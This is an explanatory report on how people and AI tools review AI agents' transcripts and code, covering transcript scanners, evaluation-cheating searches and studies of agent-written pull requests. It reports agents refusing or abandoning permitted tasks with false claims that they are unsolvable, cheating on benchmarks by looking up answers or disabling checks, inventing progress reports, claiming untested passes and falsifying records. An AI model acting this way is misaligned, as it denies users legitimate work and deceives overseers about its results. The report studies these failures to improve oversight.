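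*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) compares one person's reviews with and without AI flags. In both conditions, the reviewer checked the same 60 AI-generated video advertisements for errors, such as showing the product incorrectly.

| Scenes in which the reviewer marked the product as wrong | First 20 advertisements | Middle 20 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI findings hidden | 25% | 21% | 12% |
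| AI findings shown | 61% | 50% | 59% |

Without the AI findings, the reviewer's median time per advertisement also fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The reviewer's attention may have flagged, and the AI findings may have compensated for this. Alternatively, the reviewer may have agreed with AI findings that were wrong. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because a mark from the reviewer doesn't establish that the product was wrong. It also covers only one person, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

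The billing company could mix some false flags in with the AI's to test whether its reviewers are judging the flags for themselves. If the reviewers reject most of the false flags and confirm most of the flags on planted faults, they are adding their own judgement. If they confirm nearly every flag, they are just approving the AI's decisions.

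## Reading agent transcripts in bulk to find unexpected behaviour

Reading what the agents did can suggest questions for an AI reviewer. Several organisations that test AI models have described how they search thousands of transcripts for unexpected behaviour. Much of what they report is agents refusing, giving up or cheating on tests, but a billing company could use the same methods.

Nobody planted the faults in these transcripts, so nobody knows how many there were. The organisations can report the faults they found, but not the share they missed.

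### From an odd transcript to an automated count

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), collected evaluators' methods in an April 2026 guide. Their main example starts with agents that scored unexpectedly low on hacking exercises. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and saw agents decline important steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. They classed this behaviour as refusal and wrote a scanner for it, an automated check they could run on every transcript.

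The first scanner searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but when the researchers read more transcripts, they saw that models also phrased refusals in many other ways. So they wrote a second scanner, which gives each whole transcript to a language model and asks it to choose one of four categories, from no refusal to a refusal that lasts the entire run. They tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and noticed that the grading model sometimes continued the hacking exercise in the transcript instead of grading the transcript.

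After correcting the instructions, Dubois and colleagues compared the scanner's answers with a researcher's labels on 400 transcripts. The F1 score for detecting a refusal was 0.998, and the scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes these scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which model produced them. The comparison also showed that the definition of an indirect refusal didn't cover agents that abandoned the exercise, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the computer was faulty. The researchers added this behaviour to the definition and ran the scanner again.

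Most of these steps measure a fault that somebody has already noticed.

| Step | Can it reveal a new kind of fault? |
|---|---|
| Read a varied selection of transcripts with no fault in mind | Yes |
| Name and define the odd behaviour | No, but the definition decides what will count |
| Write a scanner for it | No |
| Compare the scanner's answers with human labels | Sometimes, if a labeller meets a case that fits no category |
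| Run the scanner on everything | Only if it has an "other" category |
| Go back to free reading | Yes, especially after a change of model or task |

An "other" category lets the scanner report suspicious behaviour that fits none of its definitions. This is in effect a small open-ended review by an AI, so it probably has the same weakness as other general requests to AI reviewers. Reviewers who use ready-made scanners skip the free reading. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists several that come with the institute's open-source tool, including ones for refusals and for attempts to use unavailable tools.

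It isn't clear how much free reading is enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a recommendation to start with at least 100 transcripts but notes that no measurement supports the number. By the rule of three, 100 random transcripts have about a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs. The Good-Turing estimate can help reviewers decide when to stop. Starting from a ready-made list of faults is risky. In the book's example, an early list left out the faults that were most common in the project's transcripts.

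### A scanner's false alarms and misses

Suppose a billing reviewer is reading transcripts with no particular problem in mind and sees an agent replace one of the company's functions with a standard one without being asked. She doesn't know yet whether this does any harm. She writes a scanner for unrequested replacements and runs it on the week's 1,200 transcripts, one for each change. It flags 100. Her colleagues read them all and find the behaviour in 45, so the other 55 are false alarms.

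To estimate how many cases the scanner missed, the reviewers also have to read some of the 1,100 transcripts it didn't flag. They draw 220 at random and find three cases.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all read | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Not flagged, read | 3 | 217 | 220 |
| Not flagged, estimate for all | 15 | 1,085 | 1,100 |

The reviewers read one in five of the unflagged transcripts, so each of the three cases they found there represents five. The estimated total is 45 + 15 = 60 cases, of which the scanner caught 75%. If they had pooled all the transcripts they read, they would have counted 45 catches out of 48, or 94%. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to pick validation transcripts from every category of the scanner's output. This ensures that rare categories appear, but it also makes this mistake easy to make.

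The 75% is still a rough estimate. Three finds in 220 are consistent with about three to 43 misses among all the unflagged transcripts, so the scanner may have caught as few as half of the cases or more than 90% of them. If checking a transcript for this one behaviour takes five minutes, the 320 checks take about 27 of the reviewers' 40 hours.

A scanner's false alarms waste time, but its misses stay hidden unless someone reads the unflagged transcripts. This is one reason to start with a scanner that flags too much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it searched its tests for cheating. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes asking AI reviewers to flag every internet search, for example, and then narrowing the definition as people read the flagged cases.

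The scanner's 75% score for the billing company applies only to unrequested replacements. The score would be the same if agents had also regenerated invoices in the live database in a hundred of these runs.

### What evaluators found in their own tests

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, in which agents based on nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The researchers first read failed runs from ten of the tasks and noticed that one model, which they call B4, kept refusing. They then measured the length of every transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in these were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

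B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its runs, so its pass rate could not show whether it was able to solve those tasks. The researchers found out how widespread the problem was by counting messages, but they knew what the long transcripts might mean because they had read some.

Other models gave up more gradually. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models said in 20–60% of their messages that they couldn't solve the task with the information provided, asked for more, or told the user what to do instead. Another model wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend". A scanner later found idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of that model's messages. Nobody would have thought to scan for this without first reading some transcripts.

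The scanner results are less certain than the refusal count. AISI checked the scanner's answers informally, without estimating its error rate, and scanned only some of the transcripts, partly because of cost. Running a single scanner on 90 long transcripts cost about £30, so running it on all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100 if the rest were as long.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes something closer to a look-back search, because CAISI went through old transcripts with a list of known ways to cheat. Three AI reviewers received each transcript with the list, examples of what should and shouldn't count, the run's score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5. People then confirmed the cases of successful cheating.

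On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, CAISI found three runs by GPT-5 and one by o3 in which the agent solved the challenge with an answer or walkthrough from the internet. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software problems from the past, o3 looked up the later, corrected code in two of 498 tasks, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have fixed the software. In one case, the agent disabled a failing check in the code.

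Spot checks would probably have missed these cases because they were rare. A reviewer who opened 50 of o3's 498 runs at random would have had about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two lookups. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench search tried to guess an answer at least once, though none succeeded. CAISI acknowledges that its scanner may have missed cases.

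METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such findings can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

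| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. The usual method also depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any run with a missed cheat would count as a success and raise the 11.3-hour estimate.

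A scanner that relies on what agents admit would miss many cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

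AISI estimated how much cheating its scanner missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified. The estimate can't cover kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised, so AISI treats its rates as minimums.

### Grouping and comparing transcripts

Free reading is slow, and several tools are meant to help readers find odd behaviour sooner. An early one, Docent, released by the research organisation Transluce in 2025, uses language models to summarise, cluster and search transcripts. In one set of hacking tasks, Docent showed that agents were calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Docent also turned up a run in which GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly, produced nonsense about "chestnut facts".

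Transluce has since added an agent that investigates a whole collection of runs. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a user can ask why a new model version scores worse, and the agent compares the scores, reads the failed runs and cites the runs behind each claim. The citations make the answer easier to check, but the user still has to start with a question.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, wanted to find suspicious behaviour before anyone had a question. Their method compares groups of transcripts, such as several models' runs on the same test. It splits each transcript into single actions and has a language model summarise every action without details of the particular task. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that actions with similar purposes get similar numbers. The tool uses these to place every action on a flat map. At each point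 on the map it then calculates

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

A large positive difference marks something one group does much more than the others. A person looks at a few actions from that area and decides whether they are a problem.

Zhong and colleagues used this method on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions in which it looked through the project's history. The test's makers had left the original code there, and the agent was copying it. With the history removed, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that they are based on 16 tasks. A loss of 12.5 points would then be only two tasks, so chance may explain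 part of the drop for those four models.

In two further trials, the researchers looked for faults that others had already reported and measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | Unsolvable coding tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1st action | 4th | 3rd |
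| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1st | 62nd | 4th |
| Random | 6th | 91st | 29th |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only for the unsolvable tasks, where agents could pass only by cheating. In the other two trials, the tool did about as well without the comparison.

On Commit0, even a reviewer reading actions at random would have reached a clear case by about the sixth. The fault was common, so it probably lasted because few people read the transcripts or because those who did saw nothing wrong. Looking through a project's history is normal for a programmer. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent doing this on SWE-bench, the model described the action as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report that explained it. The table counts a case as found once a reviewer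 opens it, so it measures how quickly reviewers reach a case but not how often they recognise the problem.

The rounding change would be hard to find this way because a single action among many thousands is not enough to form a cluster. If all the company's agents regularly replaced its functions with standard ones, those actions would form a cluster, but comparing the agents with each other would show no difference. The company could then compare this month's runs with those from before it changed models, provided the older model didn't do the same.

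*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses AI agents both to propose questions and to test them, which automates much of the work of getting from open-ended reading to a count. Agents called scouts read a sample of transcripts and suggest patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one suggestion on every transcript. The final report includes only confirmed patterns, with how often each occurs and which transcripts show it.

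A review of one collection of agent runs on difficult academic questions found that, in 94 of the 112 wrong answers for which the agent had used Python, the code ran without an error but calculated the wrong thing. Some agents had cross-checked their results using the same mistaken approach, so the checks agreed.

Manglik and colleagues also gave the reports to experts, who used them to improve the instructions and tools around an agent. The agent's success rate rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best competing system's reports. This is good evidence that the reports are useful, but not that the system finds more kinds of fault, and they describe its coverage as comparable to its competitors'. They measured coverage against a pool of everything the competing systems had found, so a pattern that all of them missed would not lower any system's score.

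*ProbeAgent* (2026), which sorts agents' failures into groups and writes a description of each group, has a similar gap in its test of those groups. The researchers set aside a quarter of 1,244 failures, used the descriptions to assign them to groups, and had an AI judge compare each failure with an earlier member of its group. The judge agreed with 88.5% of the assignments, but that figure excludes any failures that the system said matched no group. A new kind of failure would most likely be among them.

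Studies of agents in ordinary use are larger than studies of agents in tests. *TraceDance* (2026) draws on more than 250,000 sessions with two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. For 20,000 of these, one model picked out possibly undesirable behaviour and a stronger model grouped similar findings. People then kept the groups that recurred and that they could locate from recorded events. This left 28 kinds of behaviour, such as claiming that tests passed without having run any. The selection makes each kind easy to count, but it discards behaviour that happened only once or left no clear event in the record. The rounding change might be discarded for both reasons.

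Having a language model read every transcript is expensive at this scale. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system made by Rival, the company where Dar works. The system groups individual steps with similar text, and a language model names each group after reading only a few of its steps. In the simplest version, every new step joins the nearest existing group. A new kind of behaviour would then get an old name, and a reviewer who looked only at the names would see nothing unusual. Dar warns that an outdated set of groups can distort the view of new data. A company would therefore need to rebuild the groups from time to time, or at least read the steps that fit their group worst.

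### Users' replies as a sign of trouble

OpenAI has tried using people's reactions to decide where to look. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company searched past ChatGPT conversations, with users' permission, using reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then considered whether ChatGPT had caused each change, quoted the evidence, and grouped the problems into themes.

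The models had no list of faults to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant. It wrote code that deleted whole rows without making a backup, and the user lost all of the data.

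An open-ended code review could easily miss a fault like the macro, because the code did what its author intended. The user's complaint showed that it wasn't what the user wanted. An agent's transcript will often contain no such complaint. At Stripe, where people usually step in only after the run, any complaint would come later, in the code review or from a customer.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Reviewers are therefore more likely to find violations in these conversations than in a random sample, but most violations could still be in other conversations. If, hypothetically, the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, those would include only about 18% of the conversations with violations.

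Sheahan reports that the method also found some problems that users didn't seem to notice. In one case, ChatGPT helped someone write increasingly desperate requests for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The models picked out the conversation because the requests sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The method can therefore find a fault the user misses, but only if something in the user's messages suggests a problem. The engineer who asked for faster invoices would test the speed and thank the agent, and nothing in the conversation would point to the rounding.

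### Effects outside the transcript

However carefully reviewers read transcripts, they will miss anything the transcripts don't record. CAISI's AI reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded at its task, so CAISI added the score from a separate record. During one of its own tests in July 2026, AISI learned that something was wrong when its security monitoring, which didn't rely on the agent's transcript, flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network.

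Other effects occur after the transcript ends. At the billing company, a scanner could find the run in which the agent changed the rounding, but none of the 1,200 transcripts would show the refused refunds. The refusals would begin when customers cancelled their charges, days or weeks after the agent had finished. A reviewer would have to look for them in the refund system's records.

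## How agent-written code is reviewed in practice, and what gets through

The blocked refunds are one fault that a company would discover only after the review. To study review on a larger scale, researchers use companies' and open-source projects' existing records of who reviewed or commented on a change, whether the project merged it, and whether anyone later undid or repaired it. These records cover hundreds of thousands of changes, but they show a repair only if somebody noticed the fault.

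### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues covered 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The number of pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

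The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each person had about twice as many to handle. The company gave much of the reviewing to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
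| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Such an approval may follow a careful reading or none at all, and the records look the same either way.

After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They did not go through more rounds of revision, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

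### What a flat revert rate can mean

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers consider essentially flat. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that the figures don't measure defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain.

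The merge rate is a poor measure of faults because projects reject changes for many reasons. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

For a revert to happen, a change has to be faulty, somebody has to notice, and they have to undo the change instead of repairing it:

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × chance that someone notices × chance that they revert.

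Suppose 60 of the billing company's 1,200 changes are faulty. Staff eventually notice 40% of them, which is 24, and revert half of those, or 1% of all changes. Now suppose 120 changes are faulty and staff notice only 20% of them, which is again 24. They still revert 12, so the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 36 to 96.

The rounding change would probably never count as a revert. If the finance department found it, an engineer would fix that one line, because reverting the whole change would also undo the faster invoicing.

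The data on repairs are less reassuring than the data on reverts. He and colleagues estimate that a developer's bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no bug reports to show whether developers were fixing new faults or clearing a backlog of old ones. They also classified pull requests largely by title, and some of the increase may have come from easier classification, because AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

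The researchers looked for repairs of recent work by checking what authors did in the week after merging a change. Authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check misses faults that another developer repairs. The researchers also extended it to two weeks, but that would still miss refunds that fail a month later.

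The company could check whether the flat revert rate reflects sound work by having the same people inspect random samples of changes merged before and after the increase, with equal time and without knowing the dates. If the fault rates were similar, it probably does, while many more faults in the later sample would suggest that faults were going unnoticed. The inspectors would miss some faults too, but the comparison would still work if they missed about the same share in each sample, which the company could test by planting faults in both. It could also trace each production incident to the change that caused it, counting incidents over the same number of months after each merge.

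### How much human comment public pull requests receive

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and 16% showed some human participation. The researchers counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, so they would have missed silent approvals, which about half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company received.

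The 16% partly reflects which projects agents contribute to. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Most of the rest counted as direct review, but that category included remarks such as "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much people examined the code.

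Pull requests rarely get long discussions, whether agents or people write the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request received no comments on specific lines from agents or humans. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for pull requests made without AI.

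Bodkin and colleagues found much higher review rates in the public repositories of organisations that develop AI. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few prolific contributors. For a group they call fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between fleet operators and other contributors.

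### What people later repair or undo

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 public projects over about a year. They recorded when a later change altered or removed each line, and judged the purpose of that change from its description. Agents' and humans' lines changed at similar rates overall, but agents' lines received corrective work, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans'.

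The estimated rate of reverts alone was 42% higher for agents than for humans, but reverts were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high. So a study can find no significant difference in reverts even when agents' code needs more repairs. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that Kraishan did find a difference for one agent, Devin, whose pull requests developers reverted more often than human ones.

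The 49% depends on correctly identifying which changes are repairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied five published methods to the same 854,139 lines and found that a single choice could alter each result. Whether agents' code appeared to need more corrective work depended on how later changes were classified. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their classifier agreed closely with one researcher's labels on 100 changes, so it may be better than keywords alone, but the 49% still needs confirmation.

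Researchers can also look for faults without waiting for a developer to notice them. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on each change and got 51% more high-severity warnings per line from agents' code than from humans' code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated checker to compare projects before and after 1,210 merged agent bug fixes. Most of the new problems were patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less frequent but often severe. Some scanner warnings are false alarms, but these results show that merging a change is weak evidence that it is sound.

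Xia and Miller also compared how often agents' and humans' lines were later changed in projects with different review habits. The ratio of the agents' rate to the humans' rate was about 6% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review, with a plausible range from almost no increase to about 12%. These rates count all later changes, not only fixes. Projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or less careful developers, so more review might not reduce maintenance.

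### Repeated code that reviewers don't object to

A pull request can work correctly and still make a project harder to maintain. In *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues measured how often agents write a new function when the project already has a similar one. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every existing one by purpose and recorded the highest similarity. Hodoscope compares agents' actions in much the same way.

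Across 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Because each score is a maximum, a pull request with more new functions tends to score higher even if its individual functions are no more repetitive, and the researchers report no adjustment for this. They excluded functions that had only been moved or renamed, but checked only ten cases by hand.

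This repetition causes trouble later. If an agent wrote a second rounding function for the billing company's tax code, an engineer who corrected the first might not know about the second.

Huang and colleagues then used an automated classifier to judge the emotions in human review comments on a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but reviewers may instead be less inclined to get angry at a machine. The study doesn't show whether reviewers of the most repetitive pull requests noticed the repetition, and they could have pointed it out without sounding angry.

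### What people say about their review habits

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, published its survey *State of AI Coding 2026* in June 2026. According to Business Wire, New Relic commissioned Hanover Research to run the survey online. The respondents were technology leaders, apparently a little over 200 of them, and 67% said that AI writes or substantially reworks between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code.

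New Relic (2026) reports that 62% of leaders in the same survey said their teams often trust AI-generated code enough to ship it without checking it line by line. The figure measures leaders' beliefs about their teams, not the share of AI-written code that ships unread. Without the same question about human-written code, it also can't show that AI has changed how often teams do this.

According to New Relic, 94% of leaders rated the quality of AI code above that of human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents after it shipped. A company that ships much more code could have more incidents even if each change were as safe as before. New Relic also has a commercial interest in concluding that problems appear after review, because it sells products for finding them at that stage.

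In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, however, most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones, though they reported using a similar range of checks for both. The survey did not observe what they actually did. The records in He et al. do show what reviewers did, but they only identify who approved a change, not whether that person read every line.

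### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI has an AI reviewer check every pull request in its own repositories. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they trained it to raise few false alarms, even if it then misses some real faults, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

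value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes, a false alarm does harm equal to another 15 minutes, and a correct comment saves two hours. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct is worth 60 − 15 − 7.5 = 37.5 minutes. One with a 10% chance is worth 12 − 15 − 13.5 = −16.5 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it.

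A warning about the rounding change might fall into the second group. If the company would otherwise spend 20 hours correcting invoices, the same 10% chance would make the warning worth about an hour and a half. An AI reviewer can't learn from the code alone how long those corrections would take. OpenAI lets teams give the reviewer their own instructions, so a billing team could tell it to report even doubtful problems with money.

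The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

These figures, from late 2025, show that developers find many of the comments useful. They do not measure accuracy, since an author can act on a wrong comment or dismiss a correct one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) describes spending an hour on a comment she had thought was wrong before realising it was right. The figures also do not show how many faults the reviewer missed. OpenAI tested the reviewer on problems people had already confirmed, and it found a smaller share of those in Codex's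 code than in human code.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. In her talk, Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer this way, though she does not consider the problem severe yet. She also points out that the reviewer and the coding agent are the same model, which might learn to write code that its own reviews don't flag. Her team reports fewer bug fixes after merging but gives no figures.

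### Does a person have to read every line?

Some programmers think a person must read every line an agent writes. Others read the specification and tests, try out the running product, and leave the diff to AI reviewers.

The strongest reason to read every line is to catch changes that nobody requested. Specifications and tests are unlikely to cover a rounding rule that the agent had no reason to touch, but a person reading the diff will at least see that one function has replaced another. Specifications and tests are also unlikely to reveal duplicated code, because the product works the same whether the agent reused a function or wrote it again. An AI reviewer might catch both problems, but if it is the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

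Reading code also helps people understand the software they are responsible for. Trębacz worries that companies will produce so much code that they stop understanding it, which would leave more room for undetected faults. Xia and Miller found that agents' code changes more in projects with less review. This fits this view, but it is only a correlation and doesn't show that anyone in the projects with more review read every line.

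Those who leave the diff to AI can reply that a rule to read everything won't make people do it. The billing reviewers don't have the time, and at He and colleagues' company, the typical reviewer handled the extra work by approving more changes without comment. In the experiments on developers, even careful readers missed many flaws in short changes. On this view, a person does more good by deciding what the software must do and checking that it does it. A written rule that half a cent always rounds up, with a test that runs on every change, would catch the rounding fault however busy the reviewers were.

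Some faults are also easier to find in the running product, such as the blocked refunds, which the diff doesn't show. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* says that failures between connected services often show up in production data after the review. It draws on New Relic's survey, so it is not independent support.

The field data on AI reviewers are encouraging but limited. He and colleagues found no rise in the revert rate as AI took over much of the reviewing, though unnoticed faults could explain that. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), by a company that makes coding agents, says that developers accept its AI reviewer's suggestions almost as often as those of human reviewers. But its measure gives a reviewer a perfect score on any pull request where the reviewer suggests nothing, even if the code has a fault. People at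 OpenHands still review the code too, usually after the AI has commented.

Neither side has a direct comparison of the two approaches on the same code. A company could run one by randomly assigning changes either to a person who reads every line or to a person who spends the same time on the specification, tests and product while an AI reads the diff. It would need to plant several kinds of fault, including unrequested changes and failures outside the diff, and count how many each approach caught.

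## Choosing which items to inspect when time is limited

If reviewers at the billing company choose at random, each of the agents' 1,200 code changes has a 13% chance of being read. Reviewers who can guess which changes are faulty will open more of the faulty ones than they would by choosing at random, and reviewers who guess wrongly may open fewer.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that the number of checks should depend on the risk of the change. A risky change would get several independent checks, such as automated analysis, tests and a trial release, while a change to documentation would get far fewer. If people have to read every line, agents can't deliver more than people can read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also treats the supply of human judgement as limited, since it doesn't grow when agents produce more.

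### Signals that a change may be faulty

Meta, which owns Facebook, scores every proposed code change for risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score mainly predicts whether a change will cause a production incident, a failure in a live service. In the paper's example, flagging 10% of changes would catch 60% of those that cause incidents, six times as many as a random 10% would contain. The other 40% would be among the unflagged changes. The score is also of little use for finding faults that never cause an incident, such as a missing cent.

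The most natural way to choose is by how much damage an item could cause. The billing reviewers would then read changes to payments first. But to judge the damage, a reviewer has to imagine what could go wrong, so she would miss a fault in a change that looks harmless. The rounding change looks harmless to anyone who assumes it is just tidying.

Reviewers can also choose changes by which parts of the system they touch. For human-written code, Meta excludes certain areas from automatic approval, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI agent that would check whether a change touches files with many past defects, files that change often, or code that other parts depend on. The agent would explain its risk score and report low confidence when a file has little history. Choosing by location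 misses faults whose effects appear elsewhere, such as the blocked refunds, if nobody has recorded that the refund code depends on the invoice total. A file's defect history also omits defects that nobody noticed.

Large changes give an agent more chances to make a mistake and are harder to read. Meta's AI reviewer won't approve a change on its own if it predicts that the review will take much effort. Reviewers who inspect only large changes will miss a fault in a one-line change, such as a reversed permission check. An agent can also avoid a size limit, deliberately or not, by splitting one large change into ten small ones.

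A change is novel if it is unusual for the project or for whoever made it. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, lists similar signs for accounting entries: a seldom-used account, an author who doesn't normally make entries, or little explanation. It also warns that improper entries may appear in other accounts. Reviewers who choose items by novelty will miss a mistake that the agents make every week, because it looks normal.

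Meta uses a good track record as a reason to trust a source of code changes. Its coding agent works from sets of standard instructions, each for one kind of task. Before changes from a set can skip human review, that set needs 60 days with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Adams and colleagues point out that identical changes from two sets could be treated differently because only one set has a history of reverts. A clean record is weaker evidence once automatic approval begins, because people can't reject changes they no longer read.

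Disagreement between AI reviewers is easy to measure and may show where a change is hard to judge. But it misses any fault that all of them overlook, as happened with most of the concerns in the experiment on agent instruction files. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers tend to comment on how a file is organised, while people comment more on whether it is complete and correct. Adding a fourth AI reviewer with the same habits would probably not help much.

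Comparing an agent's summary with its record can reveal a false claim or an unmentioned change, but not a bad decision that the agent reports accurately. If the agent had written "replaced custom rounding with the standard function", the summary would match the record and the invoices would still be wrong. The comparison also fails if the agent has falsified the record, as some agents did with their tool calls during the Hugging Face attack.

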